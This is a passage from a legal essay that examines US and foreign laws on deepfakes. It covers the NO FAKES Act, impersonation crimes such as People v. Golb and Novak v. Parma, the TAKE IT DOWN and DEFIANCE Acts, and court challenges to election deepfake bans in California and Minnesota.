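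Under an exception the committee added, a defendant is not liable if the resemblance is purely coincidental and the person is not publicly recognised or has a likeness with no commercial value. This matters for AI-generated characters, which will sometimes resemble real people.

A successful claimant receives actual damages plus the defendant's profits, or the following minimum if it is larger.

| Defendant | Minimum award for each work |
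|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 |
| Organisation that is not an online service | $25,000 |
| Online service that made a good-faith effort to follow the bill's removal rules | $25,000 |
| Online service that did not | $5,000 for each copy, display or transmission, up to $750,000 |

Courts can add punitive damages for malicious or knowing violations. They must order a losing defendant to pay the claimant's reasonable legal fees, but a winning defendant recovers fees only if the claimant sued in bad faith. If the claimant's fees are $50,000, then under the invented figures used earlier, the satirist's expected cost rises from $505 to $555. The anonymous offender's rises only from $100 to $200, because the offender has just $10,000 to lose. Neither change is large. The satirist faces a more serious risk because a new claim makes a lawsuit more likely. If the chance of being sued doubled to 2%,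 the satirist's expected cost would be $1,110.

### The bill in the Senate

The committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that several senators still wanted changes, mostly to protect speech. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, warned that the bill could "inadvertently chill free speech". Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, thought it was much improved but wanted its duties better tailored to services such as music streaming and video games.

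On 30 September the bill's co-sponsor Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Ted Cruz of Texas objected. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported that he asked whether the bill might outlaw the AI images President Trump regularly shares or satire like The Onion's. Blackburn denied that it threatened free speech. The lead sponsor, Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, called it the most "ready-to-go" AI bill after hearings, technical advice and committee amendments. Cruz offered to keep working on it with Blackburn, and his objection did not prevent an ordinary vote.

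### The case for the bill and the objections to it

Coons, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that every American should decide how their voice and likeness are used, now that software can show people saying things they never said. Blackburn, another sponsor, presented the revised bill as a way to stop scammers and online predators from exploiting people's voices and faces, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026). SAG-AFTRA, the union for actors and broadcasters, gathered more than 16,000 signatures supporting the bill, which YouTube and TikTok also back.

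FIRE, a free-speech organisation, objected that an earlier version of the bill turned a narrow protection against commercial exploitation into a broad property right. It argued that politicians and celebrities would gain leverage over how others portray them, and their families would gain lasting control over how history does. *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound*, published in the Daily Journal, replies that the bill regulates digital clones and leaves reference and depiction alone. That is a good answer for biographers, cartoonists and impressionists, but it doesn't help someone whose joke depends on realism, as in case B, which is the kind of joke Cruz was asking about.

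Supporters point to the exclusion for parody, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replies that the exclusions are a closed list, narrower than the First Amendment. A satirist could still raise the Constitution as a defence, since Congress can't legislate it away, but might have to pay for months of litigation first. The words "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest" add to the uncertainty, because they could lead a judge to ask whether a joke was sincere or worthwhile. Removing those words would not weaken protection for the target in case A, because a believable fake of a private person ranting is not parody on any reading.

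The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, thinks the new right is mostly unnecessary. In *NO FAKES Act One Pager (June 2025)* (2025), EFF argues that existing law already addresses many harms from deceptive images and that Congress should fill any gaps with targeted fixes. In *Tell Congress*, the group's response to the current version of the bill, Trendacosta (2026) calls it another layer of internet censorship that misses the real privacy harms. The sponsors can answer that Maryland prosecutors had to charge the Pikesville offender with disrupting a school. But a private target in the same position would already have a strong defamation claim, and the obstacles would be finding the maker and collecting damages. EFF's argument is weaker for sexual forgeries that nobody believes, because defamation law doesn't cover them.

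Rothman has a different criticism. She told Popp in November 2025, when the previous version was before Congress, that the bill would legitimise deceptive replicas. A performer could sign a ten-year licence and have no say over what the replica did, and it could stay in circulation after the licence ended. The public might take an authorised clone for a real performance. She wants the law to target deception of the public and to require that people knowingly agree to the particular way a replica depicts them.

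The bill's defenders answer that a licence must describe the intended uses. The committee also addressed one of her complaints by no longer letting an agent sign for a living adult. Her other points still hold. Uses that a licence permitted may continue after it expires, and the description need only be "reasonably specific". The bill does not require a label on an authorised replica, so a studio could deceive the public with the star's permission. A labelled replica could still be unlawful if the star had not authorised it.

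Rothman also objects that the bill would leave many state laws in force. It would override some newer state claims over replicas in expressive works, but not claims that existed on 2 January 2025 or claims over sexual and election-related replicas. A satirist might then have to comply with both Tennessee law and the federal statute.

### Dignity as the basis

Goodyear would ground the law in dignity instead of economic loss, which would bring it back towards Warren and Brandeis. If the right protects dignity, there is no obvious reason to let a record company sue, or for the right to last seventy years after the person's death. The injury would be measured by what the target went through, which suits the teacher in case A and the classmate in case D better than measuring it by a lost licensing fee.

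American courts are wary of a dignity right against digital replicas. A right that covered every unwelcome replica would conflict with *Hustler* and *Snyder*, which protected a cruel parody and a funeral picket. One limited to intimate matters, or to fakes that viewers take as real, would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge.

Public opinion supports a similar distinction. Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace surveyed Americans for *Deepfake Privacy* (2021) and found that labelling a pornographic deepfake as fictional did not make people think it less wrong, but that labels made a substantial difference for other deepfakes. Opinion surveys don't settle constitutional questions, but these answers fit the injuries that each kind of deepfake causes. The NO FAKES Act would not accept a label as a defence for either kind. Congress could keep that rule for sexual forgeries and let a prominent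 label defeat other claims where the replica doesn't compete with anyone's work. The parodist in case B would then have a defence that a judge could check quickly.

### The four cases

In case A, the existing right of publicity fails in most states because the maker sold nothing. The NO FAKES Act would give the target a simple claim that doesn't require proof of damage to reputation. The target would have three years to sue from when they discovered the fake, or should have, compared with one year for libel in Maryland. The longer limit would help a target who spends months looking for the maker, as would a provision letting claimants subpoena a poster's identity from a service. But the $5,000 minimum award would do little to deter a maker who expects never to be found. Actual damages could be much higher for a target who lost a career, but the target could collect them only if the maker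 had the money.

The bill would make Case B riskier for the parodist. The label that defeats a libel claim would be no defence, so the parodist would have to show that the exclusion applies. State anti-SLAPP laws generally don't cover federal claims, so the parodist would also lose the chance of early dismissal, which cuts defence costs most. The person who cropped out the label would rightly be liable for at least $5,000. A viewer who reshared the cropped version in good faith would be safe if they deleted it on learning the truth.

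The bill is hard to apply to case C. The committee would argue that its image of the official is political criticism, and the exclusion for criticism, unlike the one for documentaries, has no exception for works that create a false impression of authenticity. A court might find that an unlabelled fabrication isn't "bona fide" criticism, or that the First Amendment requires treating it as such, so honest campaigns would have to guess at the rule. Even if the committee lost, the minimum award of $25,000 is small beside an election budget, and a committee willing to deceive could treat it as an advertising cost.

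The bill would add most in case D. The victim's parents could sue on her behalf if she is a minor. It would not matter that the whole school knew an app had made the image, and a label would not protect the classmate. If the image shows sexually explicit conduct, the classmate could not defend it as satire. A teenager might be unable to pay the award, though an adult offender with wages could. The bill covers making a replica available to the public, so an image posted from a throwaway account qualifies, but one that the classmate passed to three friends in a private chat may not.

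## Impersonation crimes and laws on sexual forgeries

The NO FAKES Act would make someone liable for an unauthorised replica whatever they meant to do with it. Impersonation crimes punish only people who pretend to be somebody else in order to hurt or cheat, which describes the maker of the fake in case A better than any law considered so far. State legislatures wrote these crimes for forged emails and fake profiles years before voice cloning became cheap, so judges have already worked through many of the free-speech problems. Sexual forgeries need separate laws because they injure the person shown even when nobody believes them.

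### California and Texas

The California Legislature's *SB 1411* (2010) added section 528.5 to the state's Penal Code, making it a misdemeanour to knowingly and credibly impersonate another real person online, without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. An impersonation is credible if someone reasonably believed, or would reasonably believe, that the defendant was the person impersonated. The maximum sentence is a year in jail and a $1,000 fine, and a victim who suffers a loss can also sue for compensation and an injunction. The section has no exception for parody, but a parody that would fool no reasonable person isn't credible and so isn't a crime under the section.

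The Volokh Conspiracy describes a prosecution that seems to have relied mainly on this section. Somebody had posted racist threats under the names of real people, whose employers then heard about the posts. The harm was much like Eiswert's, but the section fits a forged post more easily than a forged recording. Someone who reads a post from a fake account thinks the victim is posting. The people who received the Pikesville email believed that Eiswert had spoken, but they didn't think he had sent it. A prosecutor could argue that the defendant was impersonating Eiswert through the voice in the file, and a court might well agree. Still, judges usually resolve real doubt about the wording of a criminal law in the defendant's favour.

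Texas's law is worded more broadly and carries a heavier penalty. Section 33.07(a) of its Penal Code makes it a felony, with two to ten years in prison, to use another person's "name or persona" without consent to create a web page or post messages with intent to harm, defraud, intimidate or threaten anyone. The impersonation doesn't have to be believable. Several of the reported cases are sexual. Prosecutors charged Michael Bradshaw with posing as another man on a dating site, and *Ex Parte Anthony Travis Backus* (Lang-Miers, 2016) describes a charge over a lewd Craigslist advertisement that used the victim's photograph.

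Bennett & Bennett's *Three Overbroad Texas Penal Statutes* (2012), a post by a Texas defence firm, argues that the section also covers people who impersonate nobody, such as someone who creates a truthful but damaging web page about a person under that person's name. A trial judge in Waco held the section unconstitutional in February 2016, according to Bennett & Bennett (2016). Appeals courts in Houston and Dallas upheld it that August.

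In the Dallas case, *Ex Parte Michael Dwain Bradshaw* (Fillmore, 2016) read the section as punishing the act of taking over somebody's identity. On that reading the truthful web page is not a crime, though the statute's text still seems to cover it. The court called the section content-neutral because guilt doesn't depend on a message's topic or truth. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law serves a significant interest without burdening much more speech than it needs to, and which is easier to pass than strict scrutiny. Bradshaw had cited comedians who impersonate presidents. The court answered that most satirists don't have the required intent, and that one who does mean to harm a politician can raise the First Amendment as a defence if charged. In 2023 the Texas Court of Appeals rejected another overbreadth challenge in *Ex Parte Dan Trevino v. the State of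 Texas*.

This reasoning probably doesn't cover the newer deepfake crimes. They apply only if a recording misrepresents what someone said or did, so an official has to compare its content with the truth. Defenders of those laws will have to justify them as narrow restrictions on harmful falsehood.

### People v. Golb

The closest older parallel to the Pikesville recording is a set of emails about the Dead Sea Scrolls, a collection of ancient Jewish religious manuscripts. Norman Golb, a professor at the University of Chicago, thought the scrolls came from libraries in Jerusalem, but most scholars attribute them to a sect that lived near the caves where they were found. When museums exhibited the scrolls without presenting Golb's view, his son Raphael attacked the people involved, at first under invented names and later under the names of real people.

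Abdus-Salaam (2014), writing for New York's highest court in *People v Golb*, recounts how Raphael Golb opened a Gmail account in the name of Lawrence Schiffman, a New York University professor. Posing as Schiffman, he told four of the professor's students that someone was out to expose "a minor failing of mine". He also wrote to the provost and a dean as Schiffman, admitting to having misrepresented Norman Golb's ideas and used his arguments without credit. The university assigned a dean to investigate. Raphael Golb, still posing as Schiffman, forwarded the exchange to the student newspaper and begged it not to mention the matter. He also sent emails as two other scholars, Frank Cross and Jonathan Seidel.

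A jury convicted Golb on 30 counts, and the judge sentenced him to six months in jail and five years of probation. A first appeal removed one count. New York's highest court upheld 19 of the other 29, nine for criminal impersonation and ten for forgery. Under state law, criminal impersonation means acting in another person's character with intent to obtain a benefit or "to injure or defraud another". Golb objected that "injure" could cover hurt feelings. The court agreed that slight injuries don't count, but held that damage to reputation does, because many people, especially academics, value their reputations at least as much as their property. It vacated five impersonation counts that rested only on opening email accounts or on a message asking a curator for her opinion. It also vacated the remaining identity-theft count and a count of unauthorised computer use.

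The court overturned the three harassment convictions because it struck down the statute behind them. The statute made it a crime to communicate with someone "in a manner likely to cause annoyance or alarm", with intent to harass, annoy, threaten or alarm. The court found this vague and overbroad, since it covered any message meant to annoy, and declined to narrow it by adding limits that the legislature had left out. Dunn recalls in *The Annoying First Amendment Thicket of Aggravated Harassment* that police used the same law in 2002 to arrest Carlos Vives, a retired postal clerk, for mailing religious material. Texas's highest criminal court, by contrast, has held that a similar law on repeated electronic messages regulates conduct and not speech. Bennett and Haygood (2026) asked the U.S. Supreme Court in August to take up the issue.

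Chief Judge Jonathan Lippman would have dismissed the whole indictment. He thought the majority had brought back criminal libel decades after New York repealed it, and that anyone whose reputation suffers should sue. He was right that the statute's text puts no limit on "injure", but suing works less well on these facts. An accused person can usually dispute an accuser's word, but Schiffman had to persuade his own university that he hadn't written a confession sent in his name. Victims of voice clones have the same difficulty.

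In 2017, a federal appeals court let stand only ten convictions, all concerning the Schiffman emails. The jury had never heard the narrower definition of "injure", so it might have convicted Golb for trying to embarrass or irritate people. One email that led to a conviction said only that a rival had "put his foot in his mouth again". The judges also rejected the state court's reading of forgery, under which any intent to deceive was enough, because it would have made George Eliot a criminal for using a pen name.

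Golb had called some of his emails parody. The federal judges replied that a parody works only if somebody gets the joke, and that a writer who means to fool everyone is committing a hoax. That distinction clearly separates the parodist in case B from the person who cropped out the label, but it depends on the author's intent, which police usually have to guess before a trial.

### A joke about the police

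Anthony Novak created a Facebook page that looked like the official page of the police department in Parma, Ohio, with the same profile picture. He published about six posts in less than a day, one of them offering free abortions in a police van. He deleted comments pointing out that the page was fake. When the department posted a warning about it, he copied the warning onto his own page. Eleven people called the police, most of them confused or wanting to report the page.

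Novak soon took the page down, but detectives got a warrant to find out who had run it, arrested him, and seized his phone and laptop. He spent four days in jail. Ohio prosecutors charged him with using a computer to disrupt police operations, much as Maryland prosecutors later charged Darien with disrupting a school. A jury acquitted Novak, and he sued.

Novak lost because of qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. In *Anthony Novak v. City of Parma, Ohio*, Thapar (2022) wrote for a federal appeals court that the posts might be protected parody, but that reasonable officers could think that deleting the comments and copying the warning were not protected. A city lawyer and two judges had also told the officers that they had grounds to act. The court still had "doubts" that the page was worth a prosecution. The Supreme Court declined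 to hear the case in February 2023, despite support for Novak from the satirical site The Onion, according to the Associated Press' *Justices reject appeal from man arrested for spoofing police* (2023).

In the earlier model of chilling, the arrest and trial are part of the cost of a defence (d). Novak's case also supports defining crimes precisely. The disruption statute set no minimum level of disruption, so eleven phone calls were enough for an arrest. California's impersonation law would not have applied, because a police department is not an "actual person".

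### The new deepfake crimes

Four recent laws make it a crime to misuse a fake of any kind, sexual or not, but only if it could pass for genuine.

| Law | What the prosecution must prove besides the fake itself | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey, April 2025 | The maker's purpose was to attempt or further another crime or offence, or the maker knew that someone else would use the fake that way | 5 years |
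| Pennsylvania, July 2025 | Intent to defraud or injure, or knowledge of helping someone else do so | 5 years, or 7 for a scheme to defraud, coerce or steal |
| Washington state, July 2025 | Intent to defraud, harass, threaten or intimidate, or some other unlawful purpose | 364 days |
| Italy, October 2025 | The fake caused its subject unjust harm, and the subject had not consented to its distribution | 5 years, with a minimum of 1 |

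New Jersey's requirement is the tightest. The New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 40* lists sexual offences, bias crimes, theft, fraud, perjury and obstruction among the crimes that a fake might further. A marked-up text from the Legislature shows that an earlier draft required the maker to intend the fake for a "plan or course of conduct" to commit a crime. The final wording drops the plan requirement and also covers people who make a fake knowing that someone else will use it criminally. The Associated Press' *Creating and sharing deepfakes through tools such as OpenAI* (2025) reported the five-year maximum sentence, and StateScoop reported fines of up to $30,000.

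Tying a fake to another crime makes the law easier to defend in court, because the First Amendment doesn't protect speech integral to criminal conduct. But it also leaves a large gap. Defaming a colleague to get them sacked is not a crime in New Jersey, so a prosecutor in case A would have to prove that the maker was also committing harassment or a similar crime, which could be hard. In *State v. Burkert* (2017), the state's Supreme Court vacated the harassment conviction of a jail officer who had added lewd captions to a colleague's wedding photograph and made it into flyers, which turned up at their workplace. The court limited that part of the harassment law to repeated communications that make someone fear for their safety or intolerably invade their privacy. The Pikesville recording might still qualify, because Maryland's prosecutors alleged that Darien was retaliating against a witness.

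Pennsylvania's intent to "injure" fits case A far better, but it has the vagueness that troubled Lippman. A judge could follow Golb and read "injure" to include serious damage to reputation but not embarrassment. Washington added its offence to an existing crime of impersonation and uses the words "harass" and "intimidate". Those words fit a fake sent to frighten its target, but someone who quietly sends a fake to the target's employer could deny intending either.

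Italy's Article 612-quater is the only one of the four that requires actual harm. The text doesn't mention satire, and the prosecution doesn't have to show that the defendant meant to ruin anyone. In most cases prosecutors can act only if the victim files a complaint, which keeps them from pursuing fakes that their subjects prefer to ignore. But they need no complaint if the target is a public authority and the fake relates to its official functions. The exception therefore removes this safeguard for speech about officials, whom critics most need to be free to mock. Italian judges would still have to weigh a conviction against Article 10 of the European Convention.

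No appellate court appears to have ruled on any of these four laws yet. The three U.S. state laws should hold up better in court than the Stolen Valor Act did, because each requires both a believable fake of a real person and a harmful or unlawful purpose. Breyer suggested limits of roughly that kind in *Alvarez*. The state laws are most vulnerable when applied to fakes of politicians, since damaging an opponent's reputation is a normal aim of campaigning.

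### The federal crime of publishing a sexual forgery

The criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, punishes people who knowingly publish a sexual forgery online. It applies only if a reasonable person viewing the image as a whole could not distinguish it from a genuine one. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must prove four more things:

- The person did not consent to publication.
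- The person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
- The image is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended to cause harm, or the image did cause harm, which may be psychological, financial or reputational.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the person shown is an adult and three years if the person is under 18. For a child, prosecutors must prove instead that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The Act also punishes threats to publish, and federal prosecutors have begun to use it.

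Making a forgery and keeping it private is not a crime under the Act. The UK Parliament went further in 2025 and made it an offence to create a sexual forgery of an adult without consent, even if nobody else sees it. Under the US Act's definition, a defendant could argue that an image labeled "AI-generated" is, viewed as a whole, easy to distinguish from a real one. A court would probably reject that argument because the label doesn't change how real the body looks, but the definition would be better if it ruled the argument out.

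### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act is a bill that would let victims of sexual forgeries sue in federal court, building on a 2022 law that covers genuine intimate images. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a victim could sue anyone who knowingly made a sexual forgery, shared it, asked for and received it, or kept it intending to share it. The defendant must have known that the victim had not consented, or recklessly ignored the possibility. Labelling the forgery as fake would be no defence.

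A successful claimant could choose actual damages, including the defendant's profits, or a fixed sum of $150,000. The fixed sum rises to $250,000 if the forgery is connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Courts could also award punitive damages and legal fees and order the defendant to delete the images. Victims could sue under a pseudonym.

The bill would reach people that the criminal law mostly misses. Most users who opened threads on the 4chan board that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed were asking for forgeries, and someone who requests and receives an image publishes nothing. Because the sum is fixed, a victim also doesn't have to show how much a forgery cost her, and a lawyer can estimate in advance what a case against a solvent defendant is worth. A sum that large adds little deterrence against a defendant with few assets, as in the earlier example of a $150,000 penalty.

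The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026, and the House has held it at the desk since then (The Lobby News, *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*). Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, its lead sponsor in the House, says the bill is stuck because her name is on it (DeFrank, 2026, *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*). Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol in November to press for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026), but the House had still not voted by early December. If it doesn't vote before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to start again in the next one.

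### Why these laws may survive, and what could go wrong

A law limited to sexual images covers little political speech, and speakers can easily tell whether it applies, so officials have less room to use it against critics than they would with a general ban on harmful fakes. Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group that campaigns against online censorship, supports the DEFIANCE Act. The group argues in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that the bill's specificity keeps online speech safe from censorship.

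State courts have mostly agreed that narrow laws of this kind are constitutional. Between 2018 and 2022, the supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana upheld bans on sharing genuine intimate images without consent, and all except Illinois's assumed or applied strict scrutiny. Illinois's statute did not require intent to harm the victim. Courts may therefore accept a law that requires only knowledge if its subject matter is narrow, but a general law against fakes probably needs to require intent to injure and define injury clearly.

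Those rulings concerned real photographs, and the main harm was a breach of privacy, but a forgery reveals nothing true about the victim. If viewers believe it, the state can rely on the same interest that justifies defamation law. If the forgery is labeled as fake, neither privacy nor falsehood fully explains the injury, and the state has to defend a person's control over their own sexual image as a compelling interest in itself. *Hustler* shows how reluctant the Supreme Court can be to punish speech for being cruel. But when the Court struck down a ban on virtual child pornography in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it distinguished images of real children from wholly invented ones and observed that altering a real child's picture affects that child's interests. The same reasoning could extend to adults, though the Court has not yet decided that.

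Some sexual images of powerful people are also political comment. In July 2025 the TV series South Park ended an episode with a realistic AI-made Donald Trump stripping naked in a desert. The public-concern requirement should protect such a scene, and few viewers could have thought it genuine. But a less famous satirist would have to rely on a prosecutor's judgment about what concerns the public and, if charged, on a jury's. Congress could protect satirists better by defining public concern to include comment on a public official, with an exception for images meant to pass as real.

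Prosecutors also choose whom to charge. Two months before signing the Act, Trump told Congress that he would use it himself because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". The Justice Department answers to the president, so critics may reasonably worry about how it would interpret "harm". When the person shown is an adult, unintended harm is enough to meet the Act's harm requirement. A civil claim such as the one in the DEFIANCE Act avoids partisan prosecutors, but it gives rich and famous people another reason to sue. The Take It Down Act's other half, which requires platforms to remove images within 48 hours of a valid request, has drawn most of the free-speech criticism.

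### The four cases

In case A, Pennsylvania's crime fits best because the maker passed off a believable fake as real and meant to injure the target. The offence carries up to five years in prison. California's offence could apply if a court accepts that a recording can impersonate someone. New Jersey's requires another crime. People who share the clip without knowing it is fake don't commit any of these offences. These laws give detectives a clear reason to seek warrants, but they don't make the maker any easier to trace.

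The parodist in case B is safe under the laws of Pennsylvania and Washington, because a labelled video does not pass itself off as genuine. Texas is riskier because its statute does not require a believable impersonation, and the parodist may well mean to harm the candidate's chances. The courts there have left such satirists to raise their defences case by case. Novak spent four days in jail before anyone considered his. The person who cropped out the label cannot rely on it, and in Pennsylvania would be guilty if a jury found an intent to injure the candidate.

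In case C, New Jersey could charge the committee's staff but not the committee, because its crime applies only to a "natural person". The state would also have to show that the image furthered another crime, which an ordinary attack on an official does not. The word "injure" in Pennsylvania's law could cover the image if a court followed Golb on reputation, but a prosecutor who brought that charge during a campaign would invite the suspicion that surrounds criminal libel. Italian prosecutors could open a case without a complaint from the official. Many American states have dealt with this problem through separate bans on election deepfakes.

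The laws on sexual forgeries matter most in Case D. They apply even though the whole school knew an app had made the image, and if the victim is under 18, an intent to humiliate her is enough. But if the classmate is also under 18, the federal crime may seldom lead to a trial, because federal law generally leaves young offenders to state juvenile courts. The classmate could not pay the DEFIANCE Act's $150,000 today, but the Act would partly make up for that by giving a victim ten years to sue, starting when she discovers the image or turns 18, whichever is later. A girl who finds the forgery at fifteen could sue until she is 28, and by then the classmate may have a salary.

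## Bans on election deepfakes and how courts have treated them

Legislators wrote election deepfake laws to cover speakers like the political committee in case C, whom general impersonation laws mostly don't reach. These laws ban spreading realistic fakes of candidates shortly before a vote, usually without requiring that the fake further another crime or harm anyone. Texas passed one in 2019, and more than half of the American states now have something similar. Congress has set no national rule, and Shapanka, in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*, sees no consensus emerging among the states. Federal judges have ruled against the laws of California, Hawaii and Montana. Minnesota's law survived its first appeal, but only on procedural grounds.

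### How the laws differ

Nearly all of these laws apply only to media that a reasonable person would take for genuine. They differ in when they apply, what the speaker must have intended, and whether a label protects the speaker from liability.

| Law | When it applies | What the speaker must have known or intended | What a label does |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 (2024) | 120 days before an election | Knew the content was false, or recklessly disregarded whether it was | Parody is lawful only with the state's own wording |
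| Minnesota (2023) | 90 days before an election or party convention, and once absentee voting starts | Knew or should have known it was a deepfake, and meant to injure a candidate or influence the result | A clear parody label takes a video outside the law |
| Montana (2025) | The last 60 days before voting | Meant to injure a candidate's or party's reputation, or otherwise deceive a voter | The state's disclaimer makes the ad lawful |
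| Hawaii (2024) | February of an election year until the general election | Recklessly disregarded the risk of harm to a candidate or of changing how people vote | A disclaimer makes the media lawful |
| South Korea (2023) | 90 days before an election | Used the deepfake for campaigning | Nothing |

The state bans also differ in who can start a case. Minnesota relies mainly on prosecutors, while in Montana a candidate can complain to the state's election regulator. California let anyone who received the material sue.

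### The Harris parody

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts as "Mr Reagan", published an imitation campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her a "diversity hire" and a "deep state puppet". He labelled the video as parody and added a notice that its sounds or visuals had been significantly edited. Elon Musk shared it on X, which he owns, without mentioning the label or the notice. According to the court record quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, users reshared it more than 240,000 times.

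California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such a video should be illegal, though it was Musk's post that left out the label. The facts are almost exactly those of case B. On 17 September Newsom signed two bills, AB 2839 for people who distribute election deepfakes and AB 2655 for large platforms, and announced that he had made such videos illegal. Kohls sued the same day. The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humour, later joined him.

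### Why AB 2839 failed

Judge John Mendez of the federal court in Sacramento blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and ruled against all of it in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections. He noted that deepfakes had already deceived voters, citing the robocalls in which a voice like Joe Biden's told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the 2024 primary. But the law failed strict scrutiny because it was not the least restrictive way to protect elections.

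AB 2839 covered content that was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. Defamation law protects reputation but not a candidate's chances of winning, and fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie. The statute therefore fit neither of these historic exceptions to First Amendment protection. Its requirement that the speaker know the content was false did not protect Kohls, because he knew his content was false.

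Any recipient could sue for damages and legal fees, even if the defendant had only republished the content. Mendez thought this turned almost anyone into a "censorship czar". A satirist's expected cost rises with the chance of a suit, and in a national campaign many hostile viewers could bring one.

The law also punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, which Mendez called viewpoint discrimination. A state can't easily fix this by redrafting. Dropping the harm requirement would extend the law to flattering fakes and so restrict even more speech. The state could avoid both problems by requiring real injury from a false statement of fact, but the result would be close to libel law.

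Parody was exempt only if it carried a notice that it had "been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". The notice had to be as large as the largest other text in the video, so it would often have filled the screen. California compared the notice to the disclosures that campaign donors must make, which courts judge more leniently. Judge Mendez replied that comedy is different, because a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". Deleting the size rule would not have saved the exemption, because the state would then have required labels from satirists but not from people who meant to deceive.

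Finally, the judge found the law too vague. A fake of a candidate calling for open borders might hurt that candidate with some viewers but not others. At the hearing, the state's own lawyer would not say whether the Harris video broke the law, so a satirist without a lawyer could hardly be expected to know what the law prohibits.

Mendez suggested narrower laws. The state could punish lies about the time, place or manner of voting, and false speech that actually interferes with voters or intimidates them. It could allow only candidates who had suffered harm to sue. His order protects only the plaintiffs, so another satirist in California could cite it as a strong precedent but would have no injunction to rely on.

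### Why AB 2655 failed

California's AB 2655 applied to platforms with at least a million users in the state. In the 120 days before an election, a platform had to remove a deceptive fake of a candidate within 72 hours of a user's report if it knew that the fake met the law's definition or recklessly disregarded that fact. At other times, or for some advertisements, it had to label the fake. Platforms also had to answer each report within 36 hours and remove later copies. Candidates and officials could sue if they disagreed with a platform's decision.

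Nobody could go to court over a wrongful removal. X Corp. argues in its *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) that this would push platforms to delete anything doubtful, which seems likely. X received more than 224 million user reports of all kinds in the first half of 2024. Its reviewers would have had to know who was running for office and what each candidate had really said. The law exempted satire but did not define it.

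The brief's examples show how awkward the judgments would be. In August 2024 a Harris campaign account posted a clip of J. D. Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice-president, saying that Democrats attack Republicans as anti-union "and sometimes the shoe fits". The clip stopped before he added that it did not fit him or Donald Trump. Every word was genuine, and it is unclear whether the cut made the clip a "digitally modified" fake.

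In August 2025, Mendez ruled from the bench against AB 2655, on a different ground from the one he used against AB 2839. He held that Section 230, which bars states from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, overrides the whole statute. He said no part of it could be salvaged, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025). His written judgment, the *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), protects X and the video site Rumble and leaves the free-speech arguments undecided.

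California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. It argues that AB 2655 doesn't treat platforms as publishers because they only have to obey the law and have no editorial choice to make. X answers that Section 230 forbids taking away that choice. X seems more likely to win, given how often the Ninth Circuit has called removing users' posts a publisher's job. Cahill (2026), X's law firm, counted eleven outside briefs supporting the challengers. Before California's legislators passed the bill, a state senate committee warned them that a Section 230 challenge was likely.

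### Minnesota

Kohls also challenged Minnesota's law, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had shared Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video. On 9 February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to suspend the law while their case continues.

Kohls lost because he had labeled his video a parody. Minnesota defines a deepfake as something so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. The court held that a labeled parody doesn't meet that definition, so the law didn't threaten him and he had no standing to sue. He also argued that the law would cost him income by discouraging other people from sharing his work, but the judges required evidence and he had none. Such evidence would have been hard to find, since people had shared the video 240,000 times.

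Franson did have standing, because a reasonable person could have believed the copy she posted. But she waited sixteen months after the law passed to ask for an injunction, which the court considered too long for someone claiming an emergency. She had also voted for the law. She argued that the delay should be counted from a 2024 amendment, but the judges disagreed because the amendment changed only the dates and the penalties. Under that amendment, a state or local candidate who breaks the law forfeits the nomination or the office, so a legislator has more to lose than most people who share a video.

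The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and sent the case back for a ruling on that question. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state can keep enforcing the law in the meantime. Labelled parody is probably safe for now, though Minnesota's courts do not have to accept a federal court's reading of a state statute.

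The state's expert, the Stanford misinformation researcher Jeff Hancock, filed a declaration on the dangers of deepfakes that cited articles an AI tool had made up, and the trial judge excluded it in January 2025. The exclusion matters because the state bears the burden of proof under strict scrutiny.

X Corp. filed its own suit against the Minnesota law in April 2025. It argues that the law replaces the platform's judgment with the state's, that the threat of criminal penalties will make platforms remove lawful posts, and that Section 230 overrides the law. The Eighth Circuit's ruling did not settle any of these points.

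### Montana and Hawaii

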